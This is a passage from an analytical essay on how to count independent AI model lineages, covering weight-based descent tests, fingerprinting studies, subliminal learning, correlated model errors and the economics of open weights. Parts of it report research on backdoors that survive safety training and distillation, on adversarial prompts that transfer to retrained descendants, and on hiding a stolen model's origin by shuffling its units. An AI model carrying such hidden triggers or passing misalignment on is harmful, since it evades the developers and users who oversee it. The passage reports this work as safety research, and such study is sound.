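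If the state retrains its copy heavily, using its own documents and rewarding different answers, the weights still descend from the company's training run. The model's behaviour will change on the subjects the retraining covers, and how much it changes elsewhere depends on what it keeps from the company's training.

A distilled model is nearly the reverse case, because its weights have a separate origin but it may answer like the model it was distilled from. Its developer trains a model from scratch and then trains it further on another model's answers, as several Chinese developers allegedly did with Claude.

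| | Separate by descent? | Separate by control? | Separate by behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, new holder | No | Yes | No, given the same instructions |
| Heavily retrained copy, new holder | No | Yes | Partly |
| Distilled model with its own from-scratch weights | Yes, unless distillation counts as descent | Yes | Partly |

Definitions of descent differ on whether a distilled model descends from its teacher. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, counts formal distillation as descent, but not training on synthetic data (text generated by another model). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats models as independent if they started from separate random weights, so a student with its own random starting weights would count as unrelated to its teacher.

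Chang and colleagues draw a narrow distinction between distillation and training on synthetic data, since both methods train a student on a teacher's outputs. In classic distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, while synthetic data contains only the tokens the teacher chose. Customers of a closed model mostly receive text, so a company that distilled Claude through ordinary accounts was probably training on synthetic data. Its model would then be a separate lineage by either definition.

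### How to test for shared descent

The most rigorous tests of descent rely on the order of the processing units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves all their connections with them, the model's outputs stay the same. Developers normally start training from random weights, so which unit takes on which function is a matter of chance. Two separately trained models may both develop a unit that responds to French words, but there is no reason for it to be unit 5 in both. Further training adjusts the units without moving them, so a retrained copy keeps its parent's order.

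*Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a statistical test for whether two models are related. An investigator measures the distance between the two models' weights, then randomly shuffles the units of one model and measures again. Repeating the shuffle 99 times gives 100 distances, including the original. If the models are unrelated, the original order is one more random order and has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the smallest distance. If it does give the smallest, that is evidence of common descent at the 1 per cent level.

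A faster version matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. With ten units, the chance that unrelated models would match perfectly is 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have so many more units that the chance of a near-perfect match by accident is effectively zero.

The researchers tried these tests on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and derive from six training runs started from scratch. The tests distinguished every related pair of models from every unrelated pair. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, descends from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said. The same test still detected descent after about 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the 2 trillion tokens on which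 Meta trained Llama 2.

Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code, predicted text less like Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Similar training could also make unrelated models look related. To check for this, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests correctly treated them as independent.

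A thief who knew about the test could hide a stolen model's origin by shuffling its units. The researchers built a more robust version that compares two sets of weights that a thief would have to shuffle in the same way. It still detected the relationship after they replaced parts of a model with newly trained ones. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee of the simpler tests, and none of the tests can tell whether one model was derived from the other or both came from a common ancestor. The tests also require both models' weights, so Anthropic could not use them on a rival's private model.

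Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover models' family trees without the weights. Training a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its descendants inherit part of that increase. By comparing these probabilities across models in 25 small family trees, they identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with less than 17 per cent for guessing. But they had the training examples and every model in each tree, which someone investigating a theft would rarely have.

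### Traces of Qwen in NVIDIA's models

Chang and colleagues studied whether signs of descent remain when a company retrains another company's model and releases it under a new name. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA publishes the origin of its models. Some Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. The researchers grouped the models by published origin, then checked whether two kinds of fingerprint agreed with the grouping.

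Cisco's fingerprint combines five measurements of a model's weights. VAIL's captures behaviour by running each model on fixed inputs and condensing the relationship between inputs and outputs into a list of numbers. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. For each catalogue, they then divided Qwen's share of these similar models by its share of the whole catalogue. A result of 1 means that Qwen models are as common among the similar models as in the whole catalogue.

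| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Ratio to catalogue share (12.0%) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Ratio to catalogue share (14.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the Qwen-based models run from 1.46 to 2.02 in Cisco's catalogue and from 1.53 to 2.24 in VAIL's. Both methods also ranked the three groups in the expected order, which would almost never happen if the models were assigned to groups at random. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented descent from Qwen, had no excess of Qwen neighbours. The evidence is weaker for all Nemotron models taken together. VAIL's ratio was 1.46, but Cisco's was 1.27, with an interval that just includes 1.

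These averages would not identify any particular model's ancestor. In Cisco's catalogue, a typical Qwen-based Nemotron model had about three Qwen models among its 15 neighbours, compared with the two or so expected from the catalogue average. In VAIL's, at least one had none among its nearest 100. The measure probably explains part of this. Other Qwen-based Nemotron models take up places among the neighbours but count as NVIDIA's, and the Qwen family contains many separately trained models, only one of which is the direct ancestor.

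The models that started from NVIDIA's own weights are the most relevant to the choice of criterion. They have no excess of Qwen neighbours by weights, but some excess by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may have passed on some of Qwen's behaviour without any of its weights. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot distinguish its effect from that of differences between the two catalogues and methods.

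The study also acknowledges other limits. Neither catalogue is a representative sample of AI models. Several Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the study has fewer independent cases than its totals suggest, and its confidence intervals may be too narrow. The grouping depends on public records, which may be incomplete, and the Google and Meta models could have undisclosed connections to Qwen. Shared data or design may also produce similar fingerprints. The two companies were testing their own tools, although the agreement between such different methods is somewhat reassuring.

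### What survives retraining

A test could detect a parent's weights in a model whose behaviour had changed completely, so showing that two models are related does not prove that they still share anything important. Whether descendants share dangers is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it concerns flaws that researchers planted.

Some of those flaws persist. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave models backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Some backdoors survived further training, including safety training, and others passed from a teacher model to a student model through distillation. Because the researchers designed some of these backdoors to last, the results show that flaws can survive, but not how often ordinary ones do.

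Accidental weaknesses can persist too. Adversarial prompts are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that prompts developed against a base model worked better on its retrained descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. A holder who retrains an open-weight model may therefore remain exposed to attacks that anyone can develop using the public original. Cisco concludes that organisations that find a backdoor in one model need to know which other models descend from it, information that a list of publishers does not provide.

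Other traits are easy to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning ability was almost unchanged. R1 1776 belongs to DeepSeek's lineage by descent, but it behaves very differently on those subjects.

Perplexity knew what it wanted to change and could test whether it had succeeded, but nobody can deliberately train away a flaw they have not noticed. Retrained copies are therefore likely to differ more in their visible traits than in their undiscovered ones. This is a reason to keep counting copies by descent when the concern is hidden misalignment.

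### Subliminal learning

Shared descent also matters when one model is trained on another's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and Nature published their paper in 2026. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes how they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that could refer to the preference, then trained a second model on the lists. When both models came from the same base model, the second developed a preference for owls too.

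Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained some models to misbehave and had them write worked solutions to mathematics problems. Student models trained on the filtered solutions still began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The effect seemed to require that teacher and student share a base model. Training on numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of the same model but not to a Qwen model.

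Cloud and colleagues proved a mathematical result that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Intuitively, the change that made the teacher like owls also slightly changed the numbers it writes, and a student that started with the same weights can most easily imitate those numbers by making the same change. A student with different starting weights can imitate them through changes unrelated to owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It measured ten traits and found that their internal signals partly depend on the particular model and transfer less reliably to others.

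In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) later reproduced the effect in Qwen, but found it weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In one Qwen experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

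Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. They found that the trait passed most strongly with an addition of intermediate size, and stopped passing when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a trait passed when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

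Tang and colleagues also showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two don't share a base. They trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, and in 19 per cent when their starting weights and the order of their training data differed. In the successful runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points with a shared model and less than 1 without one.

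The difference largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is partly because the probabilities include those for the animal's own name. In related tests, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect. The result gives some support to the distinction Chang and colleagues draw. A student that learns from full probabilities can pick up traits from an unrelated teacher fairly easily, while one that learns from text picks them up mainly from a related one.

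These experiments involve small models and simple preferences, so they are weak evidence about complex goals in frontier models. But if the pattern holds, two retrained copies of one model may not stay as separate as they look. Developers who build on the same open weights and train on outputs from each other's models could pass hidden traits between those models, even after filtering the data.

### Whether instructions matter more than weights

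Another view is that an AI's identity lies in the character it plays rather than in its weights. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. The underlying model can play many characters, and the conversation so far, including any hidden instructions from the developer, determines which one appears. If goals belong to the character, twelve holders who give the same model different instructions may have twelve AIs with different goals.

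A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the instruction it is given. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under an instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they asked the student for its favourite animal under the same instruction, it mentioned wolves about 98 per cent of the time. Under Qwen's usual instruction, the same weights did so about 1 per cent of the time.

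Later training can also change a model far more than its developer intends. Nief and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task made models misbehave on many others. A short period of retraining could give two descendants of the same model different characters even though they still share nearly all their weights.

This is a good reason not to infer shared goals from shared descent alone, but a weaker reason to count every differently instructed copy as a separate lineage. The weights still determine how a model responds to each context. Anyone with the Qwen model above could turn its fondness for wolves on or off by changing one sentence. Similarly, copies in different roles that share a backdoor might behave differently for years and then all fail in response to the same trigger.

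The disagreement therefore depends on where dangerous behaviour comes from. If it comes mostly from what holders ask their models to do, the number of independently controlled copies matters more than the number of lineages. If it comes from dispositions that training created by accident, giving copies different instructions offers much less protection.

### Separately trained models make similar mistakes

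Separate training does not guarantee different behaviour either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

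If that trend continues, the best models will also be the least independent. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although they knew of no public connection between the two. Such close agreement could justify testing for descent, but it is not enough to establish it.

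Other tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

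Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to interpret such figures. Two students who learned separately will both tend to fail the hardest exam questions, so their shared failures don't show that one copied the other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess correlation between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues.

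Jo and colleagues' second experiment suggests the opposite. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether the OpenAI models are truly independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their similarity.

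*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) partly avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from people's answers. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had also answered each question. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of that shortfall. This does not fully answer Jo and colleagues, because people and models may find different questions hard, but it makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for most of the correlation.

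### Two formulas for the effective number of lineages

Unequal use and similar behaviour, the two reasons for adjusting a plain count of lineages, call for separate corrections.

For unequal use, let *s* be each lineage's share of holders. The effective number is

1 / Σ*s*²,

where Σ means adding up the squared shares of all the lineages. As an illustration, suppose that twelve holders use three lineages, with five holders on one, four on another and three on the last. The shares are 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, their squares add up to 50/144, and the effective number is about 2.9. If ten of the twelve used one lineage and the other two holders used one each, it would be only about 1.4. The shares can also represent computing power instead of holders, which gives more weight to operators at scale.

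For similar behaviour, let *n* be the number of lineages and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. The effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides their variance by *n*, but averaging correlated ones reduces it by less. The formula gives the number of independent measurements that would reduce the variance by the same amount. For example, three lineages with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. Exact copies given the same inputs and instructions have a correlation of 1, so any number of them counts as one.

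Adding lineages helps less and less, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred lineages would count as fewer than two. Researchers have applied the formula to panels of models that judge text or other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the mildest result and Kohli the most severe. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across different families.

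| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

When shares are unequal and errors are correlated, both corrections apply, and the effective number is 1 / (Σ*s*² + *ρ*(1 − Σ*s*²)). For the twelve holders above and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.5. Correlation accounts for most of the reduction from three, because the three lineages have fairly equal numbers of holders.

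All the measured correlations come from questions with right and wrong answers. Nobody has measured the correlation between hidden goals in separately trained models, which could be higher or lower. Its size greatly affects the chance that both models are flawed. If each of two lineages has a one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both models have one is 4 per cent and the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are flawed rises to 12 per cent and the chance that at least one is falls to 28 per cent.

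## Whether free copies reduce the number who train their own models

Copying rarely creates a new lineage of models and may even prevent some, because an organisation that can download a good model for free has less reason to pay to train its own. Free weights could therefore increase the number of holders while reducing the number of independent developers. The objection from copying leaves out this effect, since it rests on the assumption that free copies don't change the number of from-scratch training runs.

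### Fixed costs and free weights

If training costs *F*, inference costs *c* per unit and a developer sells *n* units, the developer's average cost is

*F* / *n* + *c*.

Suppose training costs $500 million and inference costs $1 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens must charge $6 per million to break even, while one that sells ten times as many breaks even at $1.50.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes from this cost structure that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Large developers also benefit because one model can serve many industries, planning holidays for one customer and checking code for another. Newcomers must compete for scarce chips, data and engineers. A single producer would avoid duplicate training runs but could charge monopoly prices.

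They expected much more competition behind the frontier, where developers need fewer chips and less tacit knowledge. They also thought that one or a few developers might supply the leading models while many other companies adapted them. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, describes fierce competition among the leading developers but also finds economies of scale that could concentrate the market in future. Goldstein and Salib's reply, that demand may be large enough for several developers to recover their costs, applies to both papers.

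Free weights make it harder to recover training costs. Once a developer publishes a model, any company with chips can sell access to it without having paid for training, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference, which is $1 per million tokens in the example. At that price, a developer that trained an equally good model and sold 100 trillion tokens would lose $5 per million. Selling more would reduce the loss per token but never produce a profit, because the price covers only inference.

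A developer can therefore recover its costs only if its model is better than the free ones or has some other advantage. The free ones are now very good. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists reported scores of 90.6 per cent for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash and 89.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The scores are not strictly comparable, because developers ran the test with different supporting software. The open-weight models also do worse on some private tests.

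Someone still has to pay to develop a free model. If attracting users and developers or selling hosting no longer covered that cost, new free models would stop appearing, and some of the organisations that had given up training their own models would find it worthwhile again.

### The entry condition

An organisation gains from training its own model only if

*V*(own) − *V*(free) > *T*.

*V*(own) is what the model would be worth to the organisation over its useful life, and *V*(free) is what the best free copy would be worth, including any adaptation. Both are net of the cost of running the model. *T* is the full cost of training, including researchers and failed experiments.

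Without free weights, an organisation would weigh training its own model against the next best alternative, usually paying for access to a closed model. Free weights therefore discourage training only where they are a better substitute for it than a rented model. A company content to rent Claude, for example, would not have trained its own model even if no free weights existed.

In this illustration, training costs $500 million and the values are invented. Figures are in millions of dollars. The five organisations do not include the developer that publishes the free model.

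| Organisation | Value of own model | Value of rented model | Value of free copy | Added value of own model, no free copy | Added value of own model, with free copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 5,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Second AI company | 2,000 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Coding software company | 1,100 | 500 | 900 | 600 | 200 |
| Government | 900 | 100 | 300 | 800 | 600 |
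| Bank | 400 | 350 | 380 | 50 | 20 |

Without free weights, everyone except the bank trains a model, so there are four developers and four holders. With free weights, the coding company downloads the free model instead of training its own, and the bank downloads it too. That leaves three developers and five holders.

This result depends on the training cost, *T*, staying the same. If open models and published methods also cut that cost to $150 million, the coding company's added value of $200 million would again exceed it, and the number of developers would return to four. Free weights reduce the number of developers only if they lower the added value of training by more than they lower its cost.

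Free weights most discourage organisations whose own model would be about as good as the free one. A company at the frontier can still charge for a better model, but one that would spend $500 million to match a model anyone can download gains little except control. Free weights therefore mainly reduce the number of developers behind the frontier, who do not count as independent developers here. But some of them might have reached the frontier later, and when a company stops training models, its engineers stop gaining the tacit knowledge that comes from doing so.

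### 01.AI gives up large-scale training

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training its own large models. TechNode (2025) counts it among China's top six AI model developers. In January 2025 Lee announced that the company would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones. By March, according to The Decoder, it relied entirely on DeepSeek's open models. Lee said that it had become "imperative" to adopt DeepSeek as the company's "primary bet".

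The timing suggests that free weights were only part of the reason. KrASIA reports that staff who trained 01.AI's largest models had joined a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud by early January, about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had published its V3 model in late December, but 01.AI is unlikely to have reorganised its staff in response within days. The Edge Malaysia's *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout* reports that Lee also gave cost as a reason, saying that pursuing trillion-parameter models was too capital intensive. Cost probably led 01.AI to stop large-scale training, and DeepSeek's weights then gave it a model to build products on.

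Lee expected others to follow. In Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), he predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, with perhaps four leaders in the United States. His forecast for China has not come true so far. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers of the largest open-weight models in 2026. All three kept training their own models despite facing the same free competitor as 01.AI.

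### Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, started with another developer's weights and later moved to training from scratch. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi, and that Cursor confirmed it had started with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) reproduces a message in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

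According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to track a program's state and the cost of running them. It then continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, and finished with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

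Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb used above for Kimi K3 gives about $8 million of chip time for the base and about $24 million for Cursor's further training. SpaceX later bought Cursor for $60 billion, so $8 million would hardly have stopped Cursor from training its own base model. The free weights probably saved Cursor more by sparing it the collection of a general training set, failed experiments and months of work.

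Cursor also might not have trained a model from scratch in early 2026 if Kimi had been unavailable. The Decoder points out that Cursor was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which gave it little freedom over prices. Without Kimi, it might have kept renting their models. In that case, the free weights replaced a rented model, and adapting them gave Cursor's engineers experience they could use in a larger project.

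Cursor soon began that larger project. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, it said that a lack of computing power had held back its training and that it would now use Colossus, the data centre complex of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training a model from scratch, rather than building on an open one, with 10 to 20 times as much computing power as its earlier models. Cursor also helped train Grok 4.5 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*), which Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released in July 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips.

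Cursor therefore did not stay dependent on Kimi's weights, but it joined SpaceXAI, which was already training frontier models, instead of becoming another independent developer. The obstacle seems to have been a shortage of chips, which free weights do not fix.

### How open models help new developers

Developers who publish weights often also describe their methods, which lowers *T* for everyone else. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely follows the architecture that DeepSeek described for V3, but Moonshot trained its own weights and so started a new lineage. Cursor then copied Moonshot's weights, so its model belongs to Moonshot's lineage.

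Training methods spread in the same way. In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely. Other researchers published corrections to the method, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor adopted some of them. Cursor also tested its approach on a small Qwen model before training Composer 2. So a newcomer can avoid some expensive mistakes by reading about other developers' experiments and running its own on free models.

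Free models can also produce training data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the South Korean company SK Telecom pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Stronger open models and the company's own models generated some of that text. SK Telecom used free weights to help train a separate model, whereas 01.AI used them in place of one. SK Telecom's model does not inherit its weights from another model, but training on text from other models may make it behave more like them.

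Xiaomi, best known for its phones, published its first MiMo language model in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, although it could have used DeepSeek's weights instead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by January 2026 Xiaomi's models handled 27.2 per cent of the open-model traffic it measured on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. The head of Xiaomi's MiMo team, Luo Fuli, had previously worked at DeepSeek, so Xiaomi also acquired know-how that it could not have downloaded.

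These cases show that free weights do not always deter new developers, but they don't show whether free weights reduce the total number who train their own models. Companies that decide against training a model rarely announce it, so the public record probably undercounts those deterred by free weights.

### Governments that pay for their own models

Governments may find a model worth training even if nobody would buy it. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national AI models and offered them chips and data. In January 2026 it eliminated two of them. One was Naver Cloud, which failed the programme's test of independence because its model's image-processing component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A company that cared only about performance would have had no reason to exclude a free component that worked.

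Switzerland also paid for its own model. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they had trained from scratch on a public supercomputer. They published the weights and the training data, so other researchers can check what went into the model.

A government worried only that a foreign company might cut off its access could store a copy of Kimi K3 at almost no cost, which weakens the security case for training its own model.

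There are other reasons to train a model even when free copies are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that downloaded weights may carry hidden flaws. If the foreign developer stopped publishing, a government that had only downloaded models would have few people able to train a successor. In the entry condition, these risks reduce *V*(free) far more for a government than for a business.

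Governments can therefore add model lineages that a commercial market would not produce, but most of these models are well behind the frontier. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's total. A government would have to spend much more to reach the frontier, and it has less reason to do so if it mainly wants a model it can trust for public services.

### How derivatives cluster on Hugging Face

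Hugging Face records which model an uploader started from, if the uploader names it, so researchers can reconstruct models' family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models, some nearly 40 generations removed from the first. They found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model (one that someone has trained further) and its parent, and about 119.8 million pairs of models with the same parent.

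Those two totals give a measure of concentration. The 191,072 links form about 18.3 billion pairs, and the chance that both links in a random pair lead to the same parent is about 0.66 per cent, or 1 in 152. By the formula for unequal shares given above, fine-tuning is as concentrated as if 152 parents had equal numbers of children. The number of lineages is smaller, because some parents descend from others. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular starting point, is itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

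*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) maps a larger network of 685,139 models, using data collected in February 2026. Of these, 61,386 are base models, meaning they have no recorded parent. The largest connected family has 299,490 members, or 43.7 per cent of the network.

That family includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and a Qwen model, which their developers trained separately, so it is not a single lineage. Some users merge models by combining their weights, and one merge is enough to connect two family trees. The network also contains fewer than 61,386 important lineages, because uploaders sometimes fail to name a parent and most models attract few derivatives or none.

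Wei and colleagues also studied whether adapted models become starting points in their own right. For each adapted model, they looked at the models that appeared over the next 90 days. They counted those built on the adapted model alone (*X*), on its parent alone (*Z*) and on both (*Y*), and calculated

(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*).

A score of 1 means that later developers used only the adapted model, and −1 that they used only its parent. With three models in the first group, two in the second and one in the third, the score would be 1/6, or about 0.17. The average across 29,286 adapted models was −0.53. Most developers used the parent, so even a large set of derivatives tends to depend on a few original models.

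The most popular base models now come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. With shares like those of February 2026, the effective number of organisations supplying base models is about two. It would have been higher at times in the preceding year, when Qwen's share was nearer 40 per cent. Alibaba trains many Qwen models separately, so this is a count of suppliers, not of lineages.

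Leadership among open-model developers can change quickly. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero in January 2026, although the data cover only the ten most-used models each month. Developers who adapt free models can switch when a better one appears, so Alibaba's large share today does not protect it against a new entrant.

The number of groups distributing models can grow without adding original models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, then lost most of that share as thousands of volunteers began adapting image generators. Concentration fell until 2024 and rose again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of recent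 downloads of models less than a year old, while three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22 per cent. Counting these three groups as model developers would overstate the number of developers.

Use is also concentrated further downstream. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 2.24 per cent of models on Hugging Face are linked to a public application there, and that the most popular tenth of those models have 79.8 per cent of the links. Among researchers, however, free weights have reduced the dominance of one supplier. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models accounted for 44.2 per cent of scientific papers using a single model family in 2026, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023, while Qwen had reached 22.0 per cent.

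None of these studies can show how many training runs free weights prevented. The network that Wei and colleagues built includes 270,177 adapters, which are small additions to a frozen model, and 124,908 compressed versions. Most of the people who made them could never have paid to train a large model, so their reliance on Qwen or Llama did not reduce the number of separately trained models. The figures are better evidence that counting derivatives is a poor way to estimate the number of original models.

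### Browser engines, kernels and leaked exploits

Other software is a better guide than fabs or warheads to what happens when people can copy a product. The useful comparison is between the number of independent cores (the parts that are hardest to write) and the number of parties that distribute or use them.

| Technology | Independent cores | Distributors or users |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | Three engines in wide use | Dozens of browsers |
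| Operating systems | A handful of widely used kernels | Hundreds of Linux distributions |
| EternalBlue | One exploit | At least two states and many criminals |

A browser engine turns the code of a web page into what appears on the screen. Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko handle nearly all browsing. Google created Blink in 2013 by copying WebKit's code and developing it separately, so the three engines have only two separate origins. Chrome, Edge, Opera, Brave and many other browsers use Blink. Opera and Microsoft once had their own engines but replaced them with Google's free code, Opera in 2013 and Microsoft in 2020. The entry condition predicts this substitution, and Microsoft could certainly have afforded to keep developing its own engine.

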